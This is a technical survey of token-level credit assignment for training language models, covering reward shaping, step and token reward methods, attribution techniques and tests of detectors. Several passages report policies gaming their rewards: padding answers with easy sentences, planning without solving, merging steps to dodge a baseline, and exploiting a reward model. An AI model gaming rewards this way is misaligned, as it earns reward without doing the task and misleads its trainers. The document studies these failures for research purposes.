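The reward for riding towards the goal now equals the penalty for riding away, so riding in a full circle earns nothing. Over a whole response, the extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). The start is the prompt, which the policy can't change, and the method requires the potential to be zero at the end. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of shaping guarantees this.

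For a flagged sentence, the natural potential is the negative of the estimated flag probability. Before shaping, "km/h" has a reward of −1 and the other tokens have none. Shaping adds −1 − (−0.3) = −0.7 to "50" and 0 − (−1) = +1 to "km/h", which cancels the original penalty. The shaped rewards equal the advantages derived above because, as Schulman and colleagues show, their one-step change δ is the shaped reward when the potential is the value estimate.

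The guarantee is about which policy is best under the shaped rewards and doesn't ensure that training will find that policy. It also assumes that training counts all later rewards, as it does at λ = 1. At λ = 0, each token gets only its own shaped reward, so if the scorer wrongly rates "km/h" as a likely error, "km/h" is penalized and no later reward offsets the penalty.

Shaping also cannot correct a bad reward, because it preserves the goal set by the original reward, including any false flags. That goal changes if the developer rewards only the changes in the scorer's output and leaves out the final correction to zero. The rewards then add up to the scorer's output for the finished text, without counting the original flag.

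### Rewards at the ends of segments

Wu and colleagues used the last-token placement in 2023, in what was then an unusually detailed reward for language models. Their reward for token t was

$$r_t=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathbf 1[t=T_j^k]\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here k indexes the reward models, one for each kind of error, and w_k is the weight of model k. T_j^k is the last token of the j-th segment that model k scores. The final term penalizes every token for departing from π_init, the policy before reinforcement learning, and β scales the penalty. PPO then computed the advantages.

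Their toxicity experiment comes closest to testing placement alone. A policy based on GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, continued prompts that tend to produce offensive text. Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated the output from 0 to 1. One version of training gave a single reward at the end, based on the score of the complete response. The other gave each sentence a reward equal to the toxicity score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the single reward, so the two versions gave the same total at different times.

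| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the highest score among four responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. Sentence rewards led to lower toxicity and perplexity, and toxicity also fell faster during training.

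The versions differed in more than placement, because Wu and colleagues tuned each one separately. They ended up with β = 0.3 and λ = 0.99 for the single reward, and β = 0.1 and λ = 0.95 for sentence rewards. The higher β held the single-reward policy closer to its starting behavior, and they report that raising β lowers perplexity and raises toxicity. That can't explain the whole result, because a lower β would have made the single-reward policy's text even less fluent. The difference in λ may also explain some of the advantage, because it changes how far back the blame is carried. In a response of 48 tokens, the maximum length, a one-step change at the last token reaches the first at 62% of its size when λ is 0.99 and at 9% when λ is 0.95.

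With so few tokens, most responses could have had only a few sentences. The experiment shows that splitting a short response into sentences can help, but it doesn't test rewards inside a sentence. It also used Perspective for both the reward and the final measure.

Wu and colleagues also trained a policy to answer factual questions, using the human span flags described earlier. People judged its answers better than those of a policy trained on preferences in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and tied in the rest. An automatic check rated 81.6% of its sentences factually correct, compared with 78.1% for the preference-trained policy. These gains could come from the labels as much as from where the reward was placed. The preference reward model picked the better of two answers only 57.2% of the time, while the three reward models trained on detailed feedback were about 70% to 78% accurate on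 their own tasks.

### Why sums can favour padding

In the question-answering experiment, the relevance model gave +1 to each clean piece of a sentence and −1 to each flagged one. The factuality model scored whole sentences similarly. PPO adds up the rewards, so the total depends on both the number and quality of the answer's segments.

Before reinforcement learning, about 75% of the policy's sentences passed the factuality check. Each extra sentence therefore added an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, or 0.25 after multiplying by the weight of 0.5. The policy could raise its reward by writing more sentences of the same quality. The relevance check limited this, since just under half of the pieces failed it.

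Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time, and their results fit this account. Answers became 76% longer without the relevance model, with a lot of text copied from the source passages. They became 23% shorter when the factuality model was removed. The reward for complete answers also encouraged copying, so summation probably accounts for only part of the increase in length.

Suppose the flagged first sentence of the train solution scores −1 and the second, which follows correctly from it, scores +1, for a total of 0. A correct two-sentence solution scores 2. But if the policy adds three true but useless sentences about trains to the wrong solution, its score rises to 3, higher than the correct one's. Penalties without rewards cause the opposite problem. If a clean sentence scores 0 and a flagged one −1, extra sentences can lower the total but never raise it, so the safest response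 is an empty one.

*Stop Summation* replaces the sum with the minimum. The worst step alone determines the value of a solution, so the wrong solution scores −1 with or without the padding, and the correct one scores +1. If w is the worst of n steps, the return of step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share its return because they led up to it, and later steps get nothing. An ordinary training program can approximate this if the developer first multiplies each step's reward by a weight:

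$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest reward, so the new rewards sum to almost exactly the minimum. The developer then places each new reward on the last token of its step. The weighting resembles the softmax-weighted pooling of token scores, but applied to steps and with the sign reversed.

The difference in training was large. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, two versions that summed step rewards collapsed after 25 training steps. By training step 80, their average score on five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. In an example from the training data, the summed reward favoured the opening steps, which only planned the solution, over the steps that tried to carry it out. The policy learned to plan without solving the problem. As with padding, it collected reward from steps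 that are easy to get right.

The best results with the minimum were as follows.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Final-answer checks only | 48.3 |
| Step rewards only, minimum | 49.3 |
| Step rewards, minimum, plus answer checks on a tenth of problems | 53.3 |

The 49.3 appears to be an error, because the five scores behind it average 48.3, the same average as final-answer checks. Almost all of the further gain to 53.3 comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On two other models, adding the answer checks raised the average by two or three points. The best-supported result is therefore that the minimum made step rewards usable at all. Even with the minimum, the policy trained only on step rewards began to exploit the reward model at step 270.

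The baseline can bring length bias back. *Stop Summation* also tried subtracting the other responses' average reward per step from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and a one-step solution loses 0.1. The policy learned to put everything into one very long step. Using a baseline computed over tokens, and dividing by the maximum response length instead of the actual length, avoided the problem.

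The minimum suits mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, but it is a poor match for flags on a biography. Five invented dates are worse than one, yet if all five flags have the same score, the minimum doesn't change until the policy has corrected all five. A developer could instead count only penalties and reward completeness separately, or divide the sum by the number of sentences. Dividing still allows padding, because harmless sentences dilute the bad ones.

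### Dividing a sentence's reward among its tokens

Many methods, including GRPO and RLOO, still copy a single advantage to every token. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) contrasts this with weighting each token so that the weights in a response add up to 1. Equal weights keep the update in the same direction as copying but divide its size by the length of the response. Unequal weights can concentrate the update on some tokens without changing the total weight.

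One common choice is to weight each token by its surprisal, −log p, so that unlikely tokens count for more. If the policy gave "50" a probability of 0.3 and each of the other eight tokens 0.9, "50" gets 59% of the weight. But if the policy gave "50" a probability of 0.98, its share falls to about 2%. TWA's span penalty has the same weakness, since it also does little to penalize mistakes to which the policy gave a high probability.

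Lafuente-Mercado argues that such weights work even less well when developers train only LoRA adapters, because the adapters change the output probabilities so little that surprisal mostly reflects the original model. He proposes weighting each token by how much the adapter changes the model's internal activity at that position. In a small experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, these weights were neither uniform nor concentrated on a few tokens, and accuracy was competitive with the other methods. However, the tokens where training has changed the model most may not be the ones that contain the mistake.

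Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide the reward in two stages. They start from a single preference score R for the whole response, with no human flags on sentences. The first stage estimates how much each sentence influences the score, by deleting single words and scoring the response again, and gives each sentence a share R^(s). In the second stage, a small network gives each token in the sentence a positive number α, and the token's reward is

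$$r_{s,t}=R^{(s)}\,\frac{\alpha_{s,t}}{\sum_k \alpha_{s,k}}$$

The token rewards add up to the sentence's reward, and the sentence rewards add up to R. A developer with sentence flags could skip the first stage. If the flagged train sentence has a reward of −1 and the network gives "50" a share of 0.6 and each of the other tokens 0.05, "50" gets −0.6 and the others get −0.05 each.

The version that Chen and colleagues actually trained is more cautious. It starts from one advantage for the response, A, and adjusts it for each token:

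$$A_t=A\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here w_t is the token's share of the whole response, w̄ is the average share, and clip limits the ratio to a fixed range. This λ sets the strength of the adjustment and is unrelated to the λ in advantage estimation.

The adjustment changes the size of an advantage but never its sign, so the correct sentences in a bad response still get a penalty. It also doesn't preserve the sum of the advantages. Without clipping, their average is A, so their sum is A times the number of tokens, which grows with length unless the training loss later divides by length. The sum-preserving formula describes the idea of the method better than it describes the update.

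The experiments used the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B and compared two ways of dividing each sentence's reward, equally and by the learned shares. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those of a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on preferences.

| Division within sentences | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.5% | 12.4% | 39.1% |
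| Learned shares | 53.3% | 8.4% | 38.3% |

Learned shares mostly turned ties into wins. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy with learned shares won 54.5% of direct comparisons and the policy with equal shares won 35.4%. With a separate reward model as the judge, the figures were 49.5% and 44.6%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge.

Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that finer credit is not always better. Dividing a noisy whole-response score among tokens can concentrate the noise on a few of them. Late in training, the version that adjusted tokens without first dividing the reward among sentences had drifted furthest from the original model. In a single illustrative run at a high learning rate, rewards fell below zero for two earlier methods that assign credit directly to tokens, while S2T-RLHF remained stable.

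The full method took 81.5% more time per training step than ordinary training, mostly because of the repeated scoring in the first stage. Dividing rewards within sentences took only 0.6 of the 21 seconds per step, so it would add little training time for a developer who already had sentence scores.

However, the learned shares may not be largest on the decisive token. The network has no token labels and learns from the policy's own loss, which the paper writes as −A_t log π. If this formula is taken literally, the loss for a penalized sentence is lowest when the largest share falls on the token to which the policy gave the lowest probability. The shares would then favour surprising tokens, as surprisal weights do, and miss a "50" to which the policy gave a high probability. Chen and colleagues measured training stability and the quality of whole responses, but did not check the shares against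 human judgements of which token was wrong.

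## Finding the responsible tokens by changing the text

For the train sentence, a person only has to replace "50" with "60" to see that "50" was responsible. Nobody can test tokens by hand for every response in a training run, so a program usually chooses the changes and a reward model scores the results.

### Deleting or replacing a token

Write R(y) for the reward model's score for a text y, and y_{i←∅} for the same text with a neutral filler in place of token i. The token's influence is

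$$I_i = R(y)-R(y_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})$$

A negative value means that the token lowered the score. Each token needs one extra scoring, so the train sentence needs nine.

The result depends heavily on what replaces the token. Deleting "speed" leaves "its is 180 / 3 = 50 km/h". A reward model trained on fluent answers has seen few sentences like that, so its score may reflect the broken grammar more than the missing word. Deleting "50" causes the same problem. It leaves "180 / 3 = km/h", which is no longer false but doesn't give an answer, so the score could go up or down.

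Replacing a token with a real alternative keeps the sentence readable, but someone has to choose the alternative. Changing "180" to "150" makes the equation true, and so does changing "50" to "60". A reward model that checks only the arithmetic would therefore assign equal blame to both tokens. To assign blame only to "50", it also has to check the prompt, which gives the distance as 180 km.

### Process-to-Token attribution

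Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, apply this test to process reward models. Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference. It works on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a model, and uses the padding token, which normally fills unused space, as the neutral filler. To avoid a separate scoring for every token, P2T estimates the influence from a gradient:

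$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}R^{\top}\,(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

Here e_i is the token's embedding, e_∅ is the filler's, and the gradient measures how fast the score changes as e_i moves. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model gives the estimate for every token.

The formula assumes that the score changes linearly between the original text and a quite different one, which may not be true. Suppose the reward model turns a raw score into a probability that the step is correct, and the flagged sentence has a raw score of −6. Replacing "50" would raise it to +3, and replacing any other token would raise it to −5. The probability would then rise by 0.95 for "50" and by 0.004 for each other token. But the curve is almost flat at −6, so the gradient predicts rises of 0.022 and 0.0025. "50" still has the most influence, but its share of the total drops from 97% to 53%.

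P2T uses these shares to adjust the reward of the whole step, R_s:

$$R_i = R_s+\eta\,w_i R_s,\qquad w_i=\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the step, and η is 0.5. If the flagged sentence has a reward of −1 and "50" has a 53% share, "50" gets −1.26 and each other token about −1.03. Most of the penalty is therefore still the step reward copied to every token, which Wu, Tan and colleagues keep because the influence estimates are noisy. They add the resulting token values to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

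The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with extended reasoning | 66.7 | 69.2 |

Part of the gain comes from having step rewards at all. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, copying each step's reward to its tokens raised accuracy from 48.0 to 50.6, and dividing it among them by influence instead added another 3.2 points. Accuracy fell to 50.3, slightly below copying, when the filler was the marker that ends a chat turn rather than the padding token. That marker is closely associated with complete responses, so inserting it probably changes the score for reasons unrelated to the token it replaced.

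It is less clear that the 3.2 points come from finding the mistakes. The weights don't depend on the sign of the influence, so in a wrong step a correct token that raises the score gets an extra penalty, just like the token that lowers it. Yet when Wu, Tan and colleagues used the signs, accuracy fell to 52.6. They suggest this happened because positive and negative terms within a step don't balance. They did not compare the influences with human judgements of which token was wrong.

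The version in the CVPR proceedings uses a different formula, which makes shares proportional to e raised to the power I_i. In a wrong step, this gives the responsible token a smaller share of the extra penalty than the other tokens, because its influence is negative. If "50" has an influence of −0.9 and the other tokens have none, "50" gets 5% of the extra penalty and each other token gets 12%. A revision in October 2026 replaced this formula with the one above. The benchmark scores that appear in both versions are identical, so at most one of the two formulas can have produced them.

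### When only the combination is harmful

When tokens' effects depend on each other, the influences measured by changing one token at a time may not add up to the text's score. Suppose a reward model scores "Drink the bleach" at −1 and scores it at 0 if either "Drink" or "bleach" is missing. Each word then has an influence of −1, so the two add up to −2. If a sentence instead contains two insults and either is enough to get it flagged, removing one leaves the other, so both have an influence of zero.

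Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, avoid both problems by averaging a token's effect over every combination of the other tokens. Let N be the set of n tokens and v(S) the score when only the tokens in S are present. The Shapley value of token i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

With two tokens, both weights are one half (keeping "the" in place throughout):

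$$\phi_{\text{Drink}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\{\text{Drink}\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{\text{Drink},\text{bleach}\})-v(\{\text{bleach}\})\big]=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(-1)=-\tfrac12$$

"bleach" also gets −½, so the blame adds up to the sentence's score. The two insults get −½ each as well.

Splitting the blame equally describes the sentence fairly, but it is a poor training signal for the policy. The equal split averages over every order in which the tokens could be added, whereas a language model writes only from left to right. In that order, "Drink" changes nothing and "bleach" accounts for the whole −1. This is a better training signal because many good answers begin with "Drink".

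*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values as rewards. It replaces omitted tokens with blank spaces and scores the result with the reward model. Exact values require scoring every subset of tokens, which means 512 versions of a nine-token sentence and more than 10¹⁵ versions of a 50-token one. For longer texts, *SCAR* therefore treats phrases or sentences as single units. It also approximates the Shapley values with Owen values, which include or exclude distant groups of units as blocks, so the computation grows only with the square of the number of units.

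| Task | One reward at the end | Equal shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2 small) | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries (Pythia-1B) | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions (OpenLLaMA-7B) | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These are average scores from the reward models used in training, so they measure how well the policy learned to score highly on those models. Separate language models also judged the new policy better than the one trained with a single final reward, in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions.

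The individual token values are harder to trust. In an example from the paper, the policy writes that some film scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through". The word "sit" gets −1.8 and "disturbing" only −0.5, although most readers would say that "disturbing" makes the phrase negative. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reward model that can score partial text meaningfully.

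### Sampling new continuations

Cutting the text at some point and letting the policy write the rest avoids broken sentences. T-SPMO, a method from Wu, Tan and colleagues, sets a token's reward to the average reward of responses that share a prefix and then that token, minus the average reward of responses that share the prefix. This uses sampling to estimate how the token changes the expected reward, without a learned value model.

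If the policy's only mistake is getting the division wrong three times in ten, "50" should get −0.7 and harmless tokens zero, the same as with an exact value model. But with eight continuations from each position, chance typically puts the difference for a harmless token about 0.23 away from zero. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 170 continuations from each position, or 1,700 for a nine-token sentence.

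Finding one mistake takes far fewer continuations than measuring every token. If continuations never repair the error, the success rate drops to zero at the mistake and stays there, so a binary search can find it by testing about four positions. Eight continuations from each position are enough here, because the chance that all eight fail when they start before the mistake is less than one in ten thousand. The search becomes unreliable if the policy gets the division wrong 98 times in 100, because most continuations from a correct prefix then fail too.

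### Minimal corrections

A person who corrects the sentence supplies the replacement that an automatic test has to guess. Comparing the two texts assigns blame to the tokens that changed, as happens when DPO trains on corrected pairs. But a reader may write "its speed is 60 km/h" and leave out the division instead of changing only "50". The comparison would then blame "180", "/", "3" and "=" along with "50". Instructions should therefore ask annotators to make the smallest change that fixes the problem and to keep any stylistic edits separate.

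A model can also make the corrections. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tried this while building a monitor that stops harmful answers as a model writes them. They needed word labels for 29,000 responses and compared three ways of getting them:

- *Likelihood difference* marks a token as harmful if its probability differs by at least 0.5 between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of the same model.
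- *Deletion* has GPT-4o-mini make a harmful response harmless by removing as few words as possible, and marks the removed words.
- *Part of speech* has a language model pick out the harmful sentences, then marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them.

Li and colleagues inspected the labels by hand and judged that neither likelihood difference nor deletion gave reasonable results, though they report no figures for this. They then trained a small monitor on each set of labels.

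| Labels | Precision on harmful responses | Recall on harmful responses | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood difference | 81.8% | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| Deletion | 92.8% | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| Part of speech | 97.4% | 98.0% | 97.9% |

Macro F1 averages the F1 for harmful and harmless responses. The part-of-speech rule clearly scored best, but the test measures whether the monitor classifies whole responses correctly, not whether it finds the responsible words. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, the rule marked 33% of the words while 46% of the sentences were harmful, so it probably marked about seven in ten words of a typical harmful sentence. That is closer to copying the sentence's label to all its words than to finding the responsible ones. Marking so many words works well for a monitor that stops an answer after a few suspicious tokens. The rule would be useless for an arithmetic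 mistake, since it would mark "speed" and skip "50".

The instructions for deletion may partly explain its poor labels. One of their examples shortens "insurance fraud or property theft" to "insurance or property", which isolates the harmful words well. Another reduces a sentence about setting fire to vehicles to the fragment "in vehicles, such as cars, trucks, or boats". A third removes "regardless of" from a harmless sentence about respecting people regardless of their beliefs, so a model that followed these examples would mark harmless words in harmless sentences.

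### From a written comment to a span

Readers can also describe an error instead of correcting it, and a comment such as "180 divided by 3 isn't 50" identifies the wrong token. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns written critiques into token rewards. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique and quotes the good and poor passages exactly. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to do the same for new responses. During training with PPO, every token in a poor passage gets −1, every token in a good one gets +1, and the rest get 0.

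The table compares this with PPO using one score per response and with a version in which GPT-4o marked passages without first writing an explanation.

| Task and measure | PPO | Marked passages only | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with a human summary) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programming (problems solved) | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Questions (AlpacaEval win rate) | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

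On two of the three tasks, marked passages alone did worse than a single score. The explanation seems to have helped the model choose better passages, but it may not help human annotators as much.

Text2Grad narrows the span but still copies one label to every token in it. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the reward unequally within a passage of a summary. Giving nouns and verbs full credit and other words a fifth of it lowered ROUGE-L from 0.291 to 0.237, and letting the credit decline from the first token to the last lowered it to 0.253. Grammar worked badly as a reward, although it had worked well as a labelling rule for Li and colleagues' monitor. The experiment doesn't show that equal shares are best, because neither division depended on which token was at fault and both reduced the total reward. Human comments with equal shares scored 0.286, almost as high as GPT-4o's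 critiques.

The reward model also made many mistakes. When it marked a token as poor, GPT-4o's marks agreed 84% of the time for programming, 58% for summaries and only 46% for general questions. For general questions, it found just 22% of the tokens GPT-4o marked as poor. Policies still improved on all three tasks, so useful training doesn't require precise marks everywhere.

### Rereading the response with the comment in view

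Another approach leaves the response unchanged and changes what comes before it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the policy a user's follow-up message and compute how likely each token of its earlier response would then have been. If the message changes the probability of token i from p_i to p_i′, the token's advantage is the change in log-probability:

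$$A_i=\log p_i'-\log p_i$$

Suppose a reader comments that 180 divided by 3 is 60. Adding this comment to the context might lower the probability of "50" from 0.3 to 0.01, giving it an advantage of −3.4. The words "its speed is" should be about as likely as before, so their advantages would be close to zero. The formula also works for a confident mistake. If the probability of "50" falls from 0.98 to 0.05, its advantage is −3.0, whereas surprisal weights and TWA's span penalty would put little blame on it. The effect on "km/h" is less certain. After "= 50", the comment may make a retraction more likely than a unit, and "km/h" would then share the blame.

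Kleine Buening and colleagues inspected the advantages in 24 exchanges. When a user asked for a more formal email, "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" got large negative values. When the next message was unrelated, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, the values were close to zero. They also trained models on 14,000 real conversations from a collection chosen for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With a random sample instead, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the score for hard mathematics and coding prompts fell by 0.6.

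More specific comments seem to help. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the model either a reference solution or a critique that followed its own reasoning step by step. The model trained with the critique scored 5.3 points higher than the one trained with the reference solution and 16.1 higher than one trained using GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. They found that the critique changed the probabilities only where the reasoning failed. A bare verdict can still provide some information. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a copy of the model sees its whole response and learns only whether it was right, yet the probabilities change mostly on a small subset of tokens. A plain span flag would fall between a critique and a verdict, since it gives a location but no reason.

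The feedback does not have to come from a person. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) lists test cases and compiler errors as possible sources. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses the result of an agent's action, such as "Nothing happens", to divide credit for the action among its tokens.

### Giving each reward to its own tokens

Any extra text in the prompt can change a model's predictions, whether or not it concerns the mistake. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, control for this in a method called MRTPO, for training with several automatic rewards at once. For a database query, one reward might check the format, another whether the query runs, and another whether it returns the right result. Each check relies on some information that can be written as text, such as the error message or the correct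 query. MRTPO adds all of this to the prompt, then removes one reward's information and measures how much each prediction changes:

$$q_{k,t}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}}\,\|\,p_t^{\setminus k}\big)}{\ln 2}},\qquad w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the predictions at token t with all the information and without reward k's information. The weight w multiplies the reward's advantage, q̄ is the average of q over the response, and β is 0.5.

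In the train sentence, suppose that removing the answer key changes the probabilities of "50" and "60" from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.3 and 0.7. The distance at that position is then 0.38. If the distance is 0.02 at each of the other eight tokens, "50" gets a weight of 3.7 and the others get 0.67 each. The weights average one, so the total penalty doesn't change. The distance has no sign because the reward decides whether the credit is positive or negative.

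Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, which computes the same advantage for each reward but weights every token equally. On database queries, MRTPO raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar writing constraints, it raised two models' scores by 2.4 and 3.2 points. On calls to software tools, the final scores were close, but MRTPO learned faster. After ten training steps, the model trained with MRTPO used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO. Each MRTPO step took 10% to 20% longer than a GDPO step.

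Unlike most of these studies, they also tested whether it mattered which tokens received the credit. Shuffling the 7-billion-parameter model's token weights within each response lowered accuracy to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. Using one set of token weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%.

For writing constraints, Zhai and colleagues knew which part of the response each check examined, so they could measure how well the method located it. When a response correctly ended with a required phrase, about 40% of the distance fell on that phrase, which made up 4% of the tokens. Across all satisfied constraints, about 30% of the distance fell on the examined part, which made up a tenth of the response. The share was lower for violated constraints, at 18% on 10% of the tokens for one model and 7% on 1% of the tokens for the other. When required text was missing, the distance tended to fall where the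 text should have been, such as on the first token of a response that lacked its opening quotation mark. This could help with omissions, where an annotator has no text to mark.

### When the reward model is wrong

Deletion, gradients and Shapley values all explain a reward model's score. They explain the human flag only if the reward model gave a low score for the same reason that the reader objected. Suppose a reward model can't check division but has learned that sentences containing "km/h" are often flagged. Changing "50" to "60" leaves its score the same, while replacing "km/h" raises it. All three methods would correctly identify "km/h" as the cause of the low score, and training would penalize a harmless token, even if the influences were computed more exactly.

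P2T's accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied with the process reward model. It was 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0% with three different ones. The lowest figure is below the 50.6% that simple copying achieved with the best of the three. Changing the reward model also changes the step rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate errors in the token shares.

When a person has supplied a correction, a developer can test the assumption by scoring the text once more with the correction in place. If changing "50" to "60" doesn't raise the score, the reward model didn't detect the mistake, and its token influences can't identify the tokens responsible for this flag. A higher score supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because another token may still lower the score more.

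Methods that show the policy a comment don't need a reward model, but the comment must be correct and the policy must be able to interpret it. Kleine Buening and colleagues found smaller or less consistent gains in models that were smaller or had less training in following instructions. They also warn that the method can't by itself distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. If a user wrongly insisted that 180 / 3 is 50, and this swayed the model, the same formula would penalize "60".

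## Testing token scores, before and during optimisation

All of these methods score every token, but human flags can only confirm a score for a whole span. A detector can therefore do well on flagged data while picking out the wrong words within a span. Even a detector that picks out the right words may stop doing so once a policy trains on its scores.

### Detectors that tie on flagged spans

Obeso and colleagues give each span the score of its highest-scoring token, so their span AUC can't show which token a detector scored highest. The table applies that measure to three hypothetical detectors. Each reads the whole train sentence before scoring it, and gives every token 0.1 in the correct version, which has "60" instead of "50".

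| What the detector marks | "its" | "50" | Each other token | Span score | Token AUC against copied labels | Share of total score on "50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "50" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 53% |
| "its" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Every token | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 11% |

All three detectors give the flagged sentence 0.9 and the correct one 0.1, so each has a span AUC of 1. Testing single tokens against copied labels is no better, because the detector that marks "50" ties again with the one that marks "its", and the one that marks everything scores highest.

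The last column matters most if the scores will be used as penalties. Even the detector that marks "50" would put 47% of the penalty on harmless tokens, because their eight scores of 0.1 add up to 0.8. A test should therefore check whether the decisive token has the highest score and also measure its share of the total.

Taking the maximum also tends to give long spans higher scores. If each harmless token has a 1% chance of a false high score, a five-token span has a 5% chance of containing one, and a 13-token span has a 12% chance. In the data that Obeso and colleagues used, about one span in ten had 13 tokens or more, and these were often false claims. Length alone could therefore account for some of a detector's AUC. Their mathematics test used the highest score in the entire solution, so it doesn't show whether the probe found the faulty line.

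### A small set with token labels

The most direct test is to have people label a few hundred spans token by token. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues did this in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) for text that a model had written from a source, such as summaries of news articles. Three annotators marked the smallest stretches that would have to change for the text to agree with its source, and a token counted as wrong if at least two had marked it. If three readers of the train sentence marked "3 = 50", "50 km/h" and "50", only "50" would count as wrong.

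Their measure gives partial credit. Recall is the average share of each true span that the detector marks, and precision is the average share of each marked span that is truly wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector that marks "50" has an F1 of 1, the one that marks "its" has 0, and the one that marks every token has 0.2.

The best probes scored 0.55 on news summaries, 0.81 on dialogue and 0.56 on restaurant descriptions. A professional annotator who hadn't helped make the labels scored 0.40, 0.84 and 0.56. Disagreement between people limits what such a test can measure, and the probes' lead on summaries may partly come from learning the habits of the annotators who labelled their training data.

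The test set doesn't have to be large. If a detector's highest score falls on the decisive token in 70% of 200 spans, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Picking a token at random from a nine-token span would find the decisive one 11% of the time.

CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the signal of an error may appear before the wrong token, or only after it, when the model processes what it has just written. A late signal does less harm if the training algorithm uses returns, because a penalty on "km/h" then also counts against the earlier token "50".

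### Planted errors

When errors are planted in correct text, their positions are known without token-by-token annotation. Obeso and colleagues used this method to audit their training labels. They had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation and then insert subtle factual errors, such as wrong dates, and they recorded the position of each one. The labelling model found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it checked in the unchanged text.

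Whenever the labelling model marked a span for checking that overlapped a planted error, it gave the right verdict. All 175 misses were therefore errors that it never marked. The earlier comparison with a person's labels could not have revealed such misses, because it covered only marked spans.

The false flags may do more harm. If a fifth of the entities in real answers were invented, about 44% of the flags would be false at these rates. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that real answers may also be harder to label than facts from Wikipedia, which are easy to look up.

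This audit tests the labels, not where blame is placed within a span. An error counts as found if a marked span overlaps it and has the right label, regardless of the detector's token scores. To test placement, a developer could run the detector on the same texts and count how often the highest score falls on a changed token.

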